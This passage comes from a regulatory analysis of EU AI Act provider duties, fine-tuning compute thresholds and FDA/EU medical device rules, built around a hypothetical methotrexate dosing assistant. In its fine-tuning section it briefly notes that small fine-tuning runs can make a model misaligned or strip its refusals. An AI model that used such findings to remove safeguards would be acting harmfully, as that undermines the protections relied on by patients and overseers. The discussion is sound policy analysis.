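- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The second item is especially useful because the standard documents that model providers owe downstream companies don't have to include a list of known failures. A customer that takes over a high-risk system can now demand one. The children's hospital, for instance, could learn that the dosing assistant sometimes misreads doses given per kilogram of body weight, and could test for that before using the assistant to treat anyone. The amendment also lets authorities impose fines for breaches of Article 25(2).

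The duty doesn't override trade secrets, and it doesn't apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception makes sense only for a system that isn't yet high-risk. On this wording, the vendor of a general office assistant could use it to refuse to help, but the software company couldn't use it to refuse the children's hospital, because the dosing assistant was high-risk from the start.

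Article 25(2) also applies only to those who supplied an AI system. A company that builds the dosing assistant on a bare model hasn't taken over anyone's system, so it can't use this rule to demand information about the model's failure modes. Even where the rule applies, the original provider may not know that it does. Schnurr finds no direct duty on customers to notify the original provider of a modification, and points out that a company serving many customers through an interface can hardly monitor all their uses.

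### The written agreement with suppliers

A company that builds on a bare model has to rely on Article 25(4) instead. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. In June 2026, Schnurr described the rule as covering suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The amendment adopted that summer added "AI model" to the list, so the rule now clearly covers the model behind the dosing assistant.

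Article 25(4) requires enough help, judged by the "generally acknowledged state of the art", for the provider of the high-risk system to comply fully. Unlike Article 25(2), it doesn't list minimum contents. The software company should therefore ask for the agreement to cover information about known failure modes, since no other rule clearly entitles it to that information. A large model provider may be reluctant to negotiate with a small customer, but the duty applies to both sides, and breaches of Article 25(4) are also punishable by fines.

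Article 25(4) exempts suppliers who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, "other than general-purpose AI models". So a volunteer who publishes a small program for reading dates doesn't have to sign an agreement with every company that uses it in a medical product. The developer of an open-source foundation model isn't exempt, probably because the model contributes so much to the system's answers that nobody can assess the system properly without information about the model.

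Article 53 exempts the developers of many open-source models from giving downstream companies the standard documentation, but Article 25(4) can still require those developers to have a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk product. Anyone can download an open-source model without contacting its developer, and Article 25(4) doesn't specify who must propose the agreement or whether standard terms published with the model would be enough. The downstream company should settle this before it starts building, because it would also be in breach without an agreement.

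### Can terms of service keep an assistant out of the high-risk class?

A vendor of a general assistant has two reasons to forbid high-risk use in its terms of service. It doesn't want the assistant itself to count as high-risk under the Act, and it doesn't want to have to help customers who turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A single sentence might seem to achieve both.

Under paragraph 12 of the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the vendor presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the vendor's examples, product positioning or overall presentation promoted them. Any limits would have to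 be clear, concrete and consistent across all the vendor's materials.

Suppose an employer uses a general assistant to rank applicants, without rebranding or substantially modifying it. Under the draft, the vendor's presentation would affect the employer's status as well as its own:

| Vendor's presentation | Is the assistant high-risk? | Employer's likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any office task, with no exclusions | Yes, if ranking applicants is feasible and foreseeable | Deployer |
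| Terms exclude recruitment, but the website shows a recruiter ranking CVs | Probably | Deployer |
| All materials exclude recruitment, and no example suggests it | Probably not | Provider, with no right to help under Article 25(2) |

The draft can be reconciled with Article 25(2). An exclusion that the vendor's own advertising contradicts has hardly been "clearly specified", so it would fail for both purposes. Oddly, though, an employer that gives a general assistant a high-risk purpose would then almost never be entitled to the help that the amendment describes. If the assistant's vendor consistently excludes high-risk use, it owes no help under Article 25(2). If it doesn't, the assistant is already high-risk, and Article 25(1)(c) no longer applies because it covers only systems that were not.

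Article 25(1)(c) refers to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", which could mean that the vendor itself hadn't classified it that way. If so, a vendor that wrongly treated its assistant as an ordinary product might still have to help. The text supports either reading.

The Commission has good reason to distrust terms that merely exclude high-risk use, since a vendor could otherwise profit from recruiters while disclaiming responsibility for recruitment. But vendors may find it easiest to remove the recruitment examples and forbid high-risk use everywhere. Employers who used the system for recruitment anyway would then have all the provider's duties and very little of the information needed to fulfil them.

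Article 25(4) might fill the gap. Schnurr observes that it has no exception for suppliers who forbid high-risk use, so a vendor with no duties under Article 25(2) might still have to cooperate if its assistant becomes a component of a high-risk system. The amended text does not add one. The wording therefore favours the employer, but a vendor is unlikely to sign an agreement supporting a use that its terms prohibit, so the employer would probably have to choose another supplier.

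The draft guidelines would not bind anyone even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December.

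According to a footnote in the draft, separate guidelines on Article 25 will include examples of when a customer becomes a provider. In June, Schnurr still described these guidelines as forthcoming. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 but sets no deadline, so companies should check whether they have been published before relying on any interpretation of these rules.

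### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the recruitment assistant, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through product law, such as the dosing assistant. The postponement covers Articles 25 and 26, so a customer can't yet use Article 25(2) to demand a list of known failures, although it can ask for one in a contract.

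Published accounts disagree about when the amendment was adopted. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but the official text records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

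The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The software company therefore has no official standard yet for deciding how accurate a dosing assistant must be.

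The downstream company's duties may also change before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already offer equivalent protection and which of the AI Act's duties it will limit as a result. It may limit the duties in Article 25, among others, and companies could have fewer duties for medical devices.

The amended Article 111(2) also exempts systems launched before the relevant date from the high-risk rules, unless their design changes significantly after that date. (The Commission's May draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the amendment has replaced that date.) If one unit was lawfully launched in time, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, so the software company has an incentive to launch before August 2028.

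That protection may not last long for a product built on a closed model. When the model provider retires the model, the software company has to replace it, and regulators may consider this a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a dosing assistant made for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

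## When does fine-tuning make a company the provider of a new model?

A company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning changes the original significantly. The European Commission judges this mainly by how much computing power the fine-tuning used, and the threshold is so high that hardly any company adding specialist knowledge to a model will reach it.

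Unlike the duties for high-risk systems, the AI Act's duties for GPAI models already apply. Fines for breaching them can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

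### The one-third test

According to the Act's recitals, fine-tuning can turn a GPAI model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when. Under paragraphs 60 to 71 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

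Few companies could judge that for themselves, so the Commission added an "indicative criterion" based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The company counts as a provider if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other GPAI model.

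The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider, which the final guidelines made explicit after the consultation, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). OpenAI can retrain its own model as heavily as it likes, and the result is legally still the same model. It can be unclear who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through an interface, because the customer supplies the examples but the model provider runs the training and keeps the weights. A footnote in the guidelines says that control of the weights may be important, which would point to the model provider as the modifier.

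These rules don't seem to have changed in 2026. In May, the European Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. A late-July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), still gave 10²³ as the figure for GPAI models. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and may amend or withdraw them.

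### How far below the threshold is the dosing assistant?

For many large language models, the guidelines accept a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the software company starts from a downloaded model with 70 billion parameters, whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

1. The original training took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
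2. A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴.
3. The pharmacists' notes come to 150 million tokens, which is a lot of notes. Training on them once takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The company is about 33,000 times below the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so to reach the threshold the company would have to train on a third of the original number of tokens, or 5 trillion. Repeated passes count, so training on the same notes about 33,000 times would also reach it.

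The guidelines include a second method for estimating computation, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed), the fine-tuning would take eight chips about four and a half hours. Reaching the threshold would take a thousand chips about seven weeks.

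If the company doesn't know how the developer trained the model, the fallback figures apply:

| What the company knows about the original | Threshold, in operations | Tokens needed to reach it with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute was 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion |

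A company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model can therefore face a much lower threshold, here by a factor of 63. The dosing assistant would still not reach it. With 150 million tokens of training data, the model would need about 37 trillion parameters to reach even the lowest figure in the table.

Retrieval adds nothing to the count because it involves no training. The company's total would stay at 6.3 × 10¹⁹ no matter how many formularies it connected to the assistant.

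### What a new model provider would have to do

A company above the threshold is responsible mainly for its own changes. It must document the modification, including the new training data, for the authorities and for other companies that want to build on the modified model. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it used for the modification. If it is based outside the EU, it may also need to appoint a representative there.

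The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

If the modified model can do only a narrow set of tasks, it may no longer count as a GPAI model. The guidelines' example is a model that only transcribes speech. A company that specialised a model enough could therefore avoid the duties that the training would otherwise have triggered.

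None of the ordinary duties would require anyone to check a dose. If the dosing assistant's maker crossed the threshold, it would mainly have to produce more documentation about its training data.

### Why the Commission chose compute, and what it misses

The European Commission's reasons for using training compute as the measure are mostly practical. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which companies can estimate without testing the model. The estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%. When fine-tuning uses a third of the original model's training compute, the Commission expects the model to change enough to matter to regulators and customers. It also expects that the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen any new systemic risks.

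The threshold is relative so that it applies equally to small and large models. One of the Commission's reference models has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A company would have to train it on 12 trillion more to become its provider. That is more text than the company would need for the 70-billion-parameter model, but processing it would take about a fiftieth of the computing.

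The Commission admits that few modifications meet the criterion today and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It may matter more as companies put more effort into later stages of training. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, published online in December 2025) cites an estimate that these stages may have taken 40% of all the compute behind OpenAI's o1. On that estimate, if another company had done this work, it would have used two thirds as much compute as the earlier stages, which is twice the threshold.

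The main objection is that a small training run can change a model's behaviour drastically. The experiment that made GPT-4o misaligned used only 6,000 examples. If each were 500 tokens long, training the 70-billion-parameter model on them would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. Hacker and Holweg therefore reject the assumption that fine-tuning on little data is a minor change.

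The European Commission's guidelines don't quite settle whether a company becomes the provider of a new model when it removes an open model's refusals with an afternoon of fine-tuning. This could well change systemic risk significantly, which is the Commission's actual test, but the fine-tuning would fall far below the indicative one-third criterion. A set of answers from the Commission treats that criterion as the whole test, and most companies will presumably rely on those answers. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and a court could give more weight to the change in the model.

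The final text also leaves companies a way to avoid the systemic-risk threshold by splitting a training run between them. Under the consultation draft, a company would have become a provider if its modification pushed the combined compute past 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg supported this rule because it prevented such splitting. The final paragraphs on modifiers contain no such rule. A company that adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ brings the total above 10²⁵, yet it has used less than a third of the original compute.

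### Measuring the change in behaviour

An alternative is to test the model before and after the modification. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They are outside experts, and their proposal isn't the Commission's position. They count better prompts and access to tools as changes to the system around the model, not to the model itself.

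They prefer to compare capability profiles. Testers give both versions tasks of graded difficulty, estimate each version's level in four broad cognitive domains, and add up the differences to get a distance. If the original scores 4, 3, 5 and 4 and the modified version scores 4, 3, 4 and 2, the distance is 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The modified version would count as a new model if the distance exceeded some limit.

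The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree just because both are right, so the measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means both versions always choose the same option with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. If the observed agreement is 0.9 and the expected agreement is 0.6, the similarity is 0.75.

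Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because the Act defines GPAI models by their broad range of abilities, but these profiles are the wrong choice for domain-specific safety. If fine-tuning on the pharmacists' notes taught the model to recommend methotrexate daily instead of weekly for arthritis, its capability profile might not change at all. The second method could detect the change, but only if the test included dosing questions. Neither method is designed to measure refusals. The researchers suggest also profiling the model's tendencies, which might help, but they leave this to future work.

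Both methods also need a threshold, and Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose one because they consider it a policy decision. Since the tests would be a burden for a small company, they look for indicators that are easier to measure, such as compute, the amount and variety of data, or the number of weights changed. Nobody yet knows how well these predict behaviour, and the answer probably differs between full fine-tuning and shortcuts like LoRA. They propose experiments that would vary one technique at a time and measure the effect. They point out that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them. This is a particular problem for a compute threshold, since a company can destroy a useful safeguard with very little compute.

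### Adding a risk check to the compute test

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong because of the modification. The review draws on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and detectable they are. A company would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or the review found a major new risk. Hacker and Holweg also considered treating every fine-tuning run as significant until tests show otherwise, but thought this would be too much for small companies.

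Hacker and Holweg apply the test to several cases. A company that fine-tunes a model on news reports might cause it to accuse a real person of a crime, so the company becomes a provider however little compute it used. Retrieval from an ordinary company archive normally doesn't make a company a provider, but retrieval from the files of a nuclear regulator might. In the case closest to the formulary, a maintenance assistant retrieves outdated manuals and workers get hurt. They wouldn't treat its builder as a model provider, because the fault is in the system rather than the model. Even the strictest tests for GPAI models might miss the fault, since testers would compare the assistant's answers with the same outdated manuals.

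This test would catch some dangerous modifications that the Commission's threshold misses, but only if someone recognises the danger in advance. Qi and colleagues weakened two models' refusals by fine-tuning them on harmless everyday instructions, and a review of that data would probably have found nothing alarming. Their result casts doubt on Hacker and Holweg's view that well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns. The company would also be reviewing its own work and would have an incentive to conclude that the risk isn't "major".

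The legal basis is uncertain too. Article 25 makes companies responsible for modifying high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to models by analogy, with support from a recital. They accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether this is right. They were responding to the consultation draft of the Commission's guidelines, and the final version contains no such review.

### Below the threshold and still answerable

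The European Commission's guidelines treat the provider of a model and the provider of a high-risk system as separate roles. A company can therefore be tens of thousands of times below the threshold for becoming a model provider and still have every duty of a high-risk system's provider. Hacker and Holweg give the example of the maker of a custom chatbot that evaluates CVs, who probably isn't a model provider but is the provider of a high-risk system.

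In rare cases, a company might become a model provider without training anything. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. The company would presumably have to document a training process it knows almost nothing about. Hacker and Holweg think that a company might also become a provider by putting its own name on someone else's model, as in "PromptCompany-GPT", but this is another argument by analogy, and the guidelines don't mention it.

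The software company benefits from staying below the threshold because the original provider remains responsible for the model. If that provider doesn't supply the documentation it owes under Article 53, the company can complain to the AI Office.

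## What does medical device law say about building on someone else's software?

Medical device law holds a company that markets a device under its own name responsible for the whole device, including the parts it bought. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines the manufacturer as whoever makes a device, or has someone else make it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), a company that builds on general-purpose software usually gives up control over how that software develops but remains responsible for the safety of the device.

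The software company behind the dosing assistant would therefore be the manufacturer, and the model provider would be one of its suppliers. Whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its company declares for it, so a general model doesn't qualify just because it can answer medical questions. The software company, however, sells its product for choosing drug doses. It can't excuse a wrong dose to a regulator by saying that the model produced it.

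All of this applies only if the assistant is a medical device, and the US and the EU draw that line in different places.

### Is the dosing assistant a medical device?

US law excludes some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, explains the four conditions for this exclusion:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or continuous glucose readings.
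2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The dosing assistant easily meets the first two conditions. The FDA's examples of software outside device law include a list of the drugs on a formulary and a ranked list of treatments for a patient's type of arthritis. A dose such as "15 mg once a week" is a specific treatment output, which normally fails the third condition. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

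The fourth condition is the hard one for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends telling doctors what data the software relied on and how its maker validated it. The software company can show the formulary passage with its date and point out that the doctor hasn't given a diagnosis, but it can't describe the training data of a closed model. The FDA gives the example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Doctors have plenty of time to consider the tool's suggestions, but the FDA still treats it as a device, partly because doctors can't see which information it used or what influenced the result.

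The company could argue that the formulary is the basis for every answer and that the model only puts it into words. This is true only when the model keeps to the formulary passage. An and colleagues found that models sometimes add information from their own training even when told to use only the documents. When this happens, the passage on the doctor's screen is not the real basis for the answer.

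Small differences in design could therefore change the assistant's status in the US:

| Version of the assistant | Likely status in the US |
|---|---|
| Shows a doctor both methotrexate schedules, the disease each one treats and the formulary passages | Probably not a device |
| Gives a doctor one dose and the passage it came from | Possibly a device, but the FDA wouldn't enforce the rules if no other dose is appropriate |
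| Recommends a dose in an emergency | Device, because the doctor has no time to check it |
| Answers patients directly | Device, because the user isn't a health professional |

The last two rows follow from the FDA's own examples. The agency treats both an insulin calculator for diabetic patients and software that recommends an antidote for poisoning with the heart drug digoxin as devices. The law firm Covington says in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the January guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Still, a company that designs its product to stay outside device law avoids FDA review, and the hospital has only the company's own evidence that the product works.

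EU law has no similar exclusion for advice that a doctor can check. Software that provides information for treatment decisions is a device unless it does little more than store or search documents, like a plain search box for the formulary. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation places such software in class IIa or higher. It goes into class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously harm someone's health, and into class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The European Commission describes these three classes as low to medium, medium to high, and high risk.

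Read literally, Rule 11 puts the dosing assistant in class III, because taking methotrexate every day can kill an arthritis patient. EU guidance also considers how much the software influences the decision and how serious the patient's condition is, so the company might argue for class IIb. In either class, a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses products) must assess the assistant before the company can sell it. A company could therefore sell the same product to American doctors without any review but need a full assessment in Europe.

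### Rules for software that someone else wrote

The FDA first published its guidance on off-the-shelf software in 1999. It covers any generally available component whose development the device maker doesn't fully control, such as an operating system or a printer library. A foundation model seems to fit that definition.

Under the guidance, the software company should identify the exact version it uses, explain why that version suits the device and state its limitations. It should test the device with that version and give the FDA the test results and a current list of known defects. If the device can run on several versions, the company should test it with each. Ideally, the device checks its software version at startup and, if it finds the wrong one, warns the operator and shuts down safely.

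The FDA recommends more evidence if a failure could, without protective measures, kill or seriously injure someone. The dosing assistant meets that test, so its maker should show that the component's developer used sound methods, for example by reviewing the developer's design and testing records. The maker should also show how it would keep the device working if the developer changed the component or stopped supporting it. If the maker can't get assurance about the developer's methods and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the component may be unsuitable for the device. This guidance isn't binding, but a company that doesn't follow it needs another way to satisfy the FDA.

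IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical device software, has similar rules for "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP). SOUP is software made for general use, or older software without adequate development records. Device makers in the United States and Europe use the standard to show regulators that they developed their software properly. If a device could injure someone, its maker must specify what it needs the SOUP to do and which hardware and software the SOUP requires. The maker must also check the developer's published list of faults for anything dangerous, and plan for updates and for when the SOUP becomes obsolete.

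If a software failure could contribute to harm, the standard requires the maker to assume that the failure will happen. The maker can't classify the software as safer by arguing that a fault is unlikely, but can take account of protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on how fast a pump delivers a drug.

A model that the company downloads satisfies these rules more easily than one it reaches through the model provider's interface:

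| Task | Downloaded model | Model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | Record the exact file | Request a fixed version, if the provider offers one |
| Block the wrong version | Check that the file hasn't changed | Trust the version name the provider reports |
| Review known defects | Mostly general warnings | Mostly general warnings |
| Review the developer's methods | Public documents | Public documents, or whatever the provider agrees to share |
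| Survive the end of support | Keep running the old file | Move to another model and test again |

### Where a foundation model differs from a printer library

The FDA's reasoning assumes that bought software handles general computing tasks and the manufacturer's own software performs the medical function. According to its guidance, off-the-shelf software lets a manufacturer "concentrate on the application software needed to run device-specific functions". For example, an operating system manages memory while the manufacturer's program calculates the dose. In the dosing assistant, however, the bought component performs the medical function, because it reads the formulary and writes the answer. This component is the part of the product most likely to harm a patient, and the manufacturer understands it less than any other part.

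Lists of known defects also work less well for language models. A fault in a printer library usually has a recognisable trigger, so a tester can reproduce it. A language model can answer a question correctly many times and then get it wrong. If it gives the wrong methotrexate schedule once in every 1,000 answers to the same question, a tester who asks ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing the error. A provider could truthfully list "may state incorrect doses" as a known defect, but the company still wouldn't know which doses to check.

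The possible failures are open-ended partly because the model can be used in so many ways. The company can write in its instructions that the assistant is only for adults with arthritis, but the model will still try to answer a question about a child unless something stops it. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, describes a workshop on products built on language models and warns that a manufacturer's intent doesn't always determine what such a model produces. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, trace the difficulty to the order in which device makers manage risk. Device makers first define the intended use, then estimate its risks, reduce them and monitor what remains. This is hard to do for a model that can take on almost any task.

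Older software poses some of the same problems. No device maker has ever had a complete list of an operating system's faults, and operating systems also receive updates that the device maker didn't choose. But ordinary software often crashes or shows an error when it fails, while a wrong dose from a language model looks the same as a correct one.

The SOUP rule that carries over best is to assume that the software will fail. The software company can't list everything the model might get wrong, but it can assume that the model will at some point recommend daily methotrexate for arthritis. It can add a small conventional program that blocks any daily methotrexate schedule unless the patient's record contains a cancer diagnosis. That program is simple enough to test thoroughly, and it works regardless of which model wrote the answer. It protects only against dangers that a pharmacist has thought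 of, so the company still needs broad testing to find others.

### Approving changes before they happen

Device makers normally have to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Since 2022, US law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Such plans are still fairly uncommon. The consultancy Innolitics found in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) that 12 of the 86 AI devices the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026 had records that mentioned a plan.

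A plan suits changes the software company makes itself, such as adding a new format for dose tables. A change of model is harder to plan for because the company can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. It could instead describe the tests that any new model must pass, and commit to switching only if the replacement makes no new dangerous errors. It's unclear whether the FDA would accept a plan that doesn't specify the new model.

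Even a plan like that works only if the company decides when to switch. If the model provider changes the model without changing its name, patients are exposed to the new version before anyone has tested it. If the replacement fails the tests and the provider has already retired the old version, the plan offers no approved way to keep the product running. The company then has to withdraw the assistant or seek approval for a different model.

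According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes a developer makes to its model. The options it is considering range from recording the change in the manufacturer's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A manufacturer could not get prior authorisation for a change the developer had already made.

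In 2024, Innolitics suggested to the FDA that companies detect model changes by rerunning a performance test every night. This would probably reveal a model that had become worse in general. But a test that repeats the same 300 questions would be much less likely to reveal a new error on a question outside that set, however many nights the company ran it. A changed model could also be in use for up to a day before the test detected the change. A fixed model version and advance notice of changes would give better protection, and the company has to obtain both from the provider by contract.

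In the EU, the notified body that certified a device must approve later changes that could affect its safety or performance. A planned change may not count as a substantial modification under the AI Act, but it can still need approval under device law.

### Language-model products that regulators have accepted

The FDA has cleared at least one device in which patients talk to a language model. The device, UpDoc, helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Innolitics reports in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 and the company announced the clearance on 25 June 2026. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company describes it as the first clearance for software that uses patient-facing language models.

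IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* explains that UpDoc has two parts. A conversation service collects blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms from the patient, and a separate clinical service carries out a physician's insulin instructions. The language model apparently doesn't choose the dose, so the FDA could assess the dosing rules much as it would assess conventional software.

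The maker of the dosing assistant could copy this design. Its language model would identify the drug and disease the doctor meant, and a conventional program would look up the dose in a table. The model could no longer invent a dose, but it could still mistake an arthritis patient for a cancer patient and send the program to the wrong row. The assistant should therefore show the doctor which disease it has assumed.

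Europe has a closer precedent in Prof. Valmed, which answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment by retrieving passages from a database of validated medical sources, and shows references with its answers. *Medical co-pilot* (2025), a press release issued on 10 April 2025 by the German technology organisation VDE, announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed as a class IIb device. VDE calls it the first AI tool for clinical decision support to achieve this.

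The certificate shows that a company can get a retrieval-based product through the European process, but it's weak evidence about how safe such products are. VDE helped develop Prof. Valmed and prepare it for approval, and its announcement contains no error rates. It also doesn't explain what the company must do when the underlying model changes, which is what the dosing assistant's maker would most like to know from this precedent. Class IIb is also lower than the class that a product recommending doses of dangerous drugs might get under a literal reading of Rule 11.

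The FDA also cleared a triage tool in 2026 that Aidoc built on a foundation model, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*. In March 2026, the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to Cognita's model for interpreting chest X-rays, as Hall (2026) reports in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. The designation speeds up the FDA's work with a company but doesn't authorise sales. The number of devices built on foundation models is hard to establish, and the FDA has said it will look for ways to tag them in its public list, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

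### What the FDA is considering

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee first met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI in medical devices, and met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. The first meeting produced a set of basic questions for manufacturers. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Risks associated with use in health and care services* summarises them. A manufacturer should compare its product with a version that doesn't use generative AI, and ask whether generative AI raises the device's risk class, could spread misinformation or suits the intended use at all. The comparison is important for the dosing assistant's maker because a searchable formulary already answers many dosing questions and can't invent a dose.

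On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions. The agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The paper matters mainly as a sign of how the FDA is thinking about products like the dosing assistant.

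Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on adjusting insulin would rank high even though it is only information, and telling the user to consult a doctor wouldn't lower the ranking. The maker would then test the finished device, "and not the foundation model standing alone", on skills such as calculating doses from a patient's weight or kidney function. After that, the maker would try the device in increasingly realistic conditions, starting with past patient data. Riskier products might need a clinical trial.

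This approach replaces a list of defects with something closer to a medical licensing exam. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA chose it because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. A licensing exam works for doctors partly because a person who calculates 50 doses correctly can usually calculate the next one. Language models are less consistent, so the same score from a model may justify less confidence.

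The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices authorised, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of a model, while monitoring continues to work as the model changes. This is a good argument for monitoring, but with monitoring, errors are found only after patients have been exposed to them. That may be acceptable for advice about a rash, but it would be a poor substitute for testing before launch when the advice is about methotrexate.

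The proposal most relevant to responsibility is a voluntary master file for foundation models. The FDA already accepts master files from suppliers of ordinary software who don't want to reveal their secrets to customers. A model provider could send the FDA confidential information about the model's training data, its known failures in healthcare and the provider's commitments to announce updates. With the provider's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

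A master file would help the FDA more than the device maker, which might never see the known failures listed in it and so couldn't test for them. Model providers also have little reason to submit a file when device makers already buy their models without one. The discussion paper acknowledges that providers have limited incentive to disclose and asks what would make the files useful.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that a model can influence refusals, content policies and version control, while the device maker may have little access to information about the model. The device's legal manufacturer doesn't fully control these safety features.

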